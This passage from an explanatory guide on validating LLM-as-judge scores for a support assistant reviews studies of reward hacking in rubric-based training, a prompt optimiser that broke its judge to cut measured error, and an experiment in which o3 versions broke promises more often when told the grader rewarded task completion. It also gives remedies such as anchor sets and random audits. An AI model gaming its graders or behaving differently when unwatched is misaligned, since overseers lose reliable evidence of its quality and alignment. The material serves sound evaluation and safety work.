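A judge's scores are most likely to stop tracking true quality when developers use the judge to produce the changes as well as to measure them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. Optimisation can raise this score by increasing the bias, which researchers call reward hacking. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), Gao and colleagues showed in 2023 that training a model against a learned scorer eventually lowers the model's quality as measured by a better scorer.

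Simply picking the best-scoring change is enough to cause the problem. Suppose the support team writes 20 new prompts, none better than the old one. Their measured gains will still vary, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points from chance and 2 points from the judge's bias towards some styles. If these errors are normal and independent, the best-scoring prompt will show an average gain of about 5.2 points. Retesting the winner on fresh tasks would remove the part due to chance but leave a false gain of about 2.7 points.

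Training can push much further in the same direction. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to answer medical and science questions. A judge, either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, checked each answer against a list of criteria. Three frontier models from different companies, none of them used in the training, then rescored the answers.

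Before training, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of the medical criteria, which many teams would accept. As training went on, the judge's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria the judge newly marked as satisfied at each stage. The share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the trained model later lost a quarter of its early improvement.

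With the stronger judge, which had agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria, the share of rejected credits didn't rise, staying between 15% and 28%. But the criteria themselves were also a problem. Judges that used them preferred the trained model, while judges that gave an overall verdict without them preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

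A high score from the training judge doesn't show which of these things has happened. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained with either of two kinds of judge earned nearly the highest possible scores from that judge. A stronger judge's scores revealed severe reward hacking in the models whose training judge gave verdicts without reasoning first. The stronger judge's scores did rise for models whose training judge reasoned, but that doesn't prove their answers got better. The paper suggests that the models had found effective strategies for earning high rewards, which could raise both judges' scores without improving the answers.

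These experiments used stronger models as the reference, and recent measurements that track human ratings during training seem to be lacking. Mahmoud and colleagues report that their panel members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. But if the panel shares some of the training judge's preferences, the gap between judge scores and human ratings could be wider than they measured.

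Optimising the judge can also go wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a program that rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of software closer to reference ratings, most of them produced by another model. The program replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder, so the judge stopped giving usable ratings and its scores defaulted to 3 out of 5. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because 3 was close to the average reference rating, and the program therefore selected this version, even though it would have measured every effect as zero.

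Some declines in such a loop have causes other than the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) checked a model's repeated attempts to transcribe tables against the exact answers. Over 99 tables, revision did the same net damage whether or not the model was given the content of the judge's feedback.

### Models that learn what graders reward

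Besides exploiting one judge's weaknesses, a model may also learn to take account of its grader in general. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and company leaders preferred honesty. In the other's, these preferences were swapped.

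Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. The table shows how often they broke it.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's behaviour depended far more on what the documents said about the grader. Højmark and colleagues argue that a high score on an alignment test is weaker evidence of alignment in such a model, because the model may behave differently when the grader is absent or flawed.

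The experiment didn't measure a judge's errors, and a released model would also have had safety training. Still, the result is a reason for the support team not to reuse old validation when it replaces the assistant's model. If the new model has learned more about what graders reward, the judge may rate its replies more favourably than customers do, which would raise the judge's mean residual even though the judge hadn't changed.

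### Keeping the validation up to date

The team can keep the judge from changing by freezing everything that affects the scores, including the model version, instructions, examples and settings. If the provider withdraws that model version, the team should rescore the stored outputs from both conditions with the replacement, and never compare its scores with the old ones.

Reusing a judge also requires an anchor set, a fixed collection of human-rated outputs that the judge rescores before each experiment. With 400 outputs, if a new judge version changes 5% of the marks, the standard error of the shift in the pass rate is about 1.1 points. A true net shift of three points would then be statistically significant about three times in four. The set should include outputs from several past prompts and models, because a new version could become more lenient towards some and stricter towards others.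 Nobody should use the set to tune the judge.

An anchor set contains only old outputs, so it can't reveal a problem with new ones. The team has to label a random sample from every new condition, at least until it has a long record of similar changes. It can use these labels to correct the current effect estimate and extend that record. Plotting the mean residual for successive versions of the assistant would also help detect reward hacking. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the gap between a training judge and a stronger one in this way, because a constant bias in either judge can't make the gap grow.

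Once the team starts releasing some changes on the judge's score alone, it stops learning whether those releases work. Schultzberg simulated a company that considered 150 changes per period and promised that at most 10% of those it shipped without a live test would be harmful or useless. From the seventh period, large gains in the score stopped bringing gains for users. The company still shipped about 19 changes per period, and 31% of them were harmful or useless. Live tests on the undecided changes exposed the problem in only 1.7% of simulations, because it mainly affected changes that skipped those tests.

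The remedy is to run live tests on a random share of the changes that the rule would ship, while still releasing those changes to most users. The share must be random because results from only the suspicious changes would not represent the rest. When the company audited 40% of the changes, it detected the problem in 96% of simulations, typically three or four periods after the problem began. It then went back to live tests for every change of that kind.

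A small team would learn much more slowly. If the support team considered one change a week and shipped 14% of them under the rule, as in the running example, it would ship about seven a year. Auditing 40% of those would give it only about three results a year, so it would do better to audit all seven.
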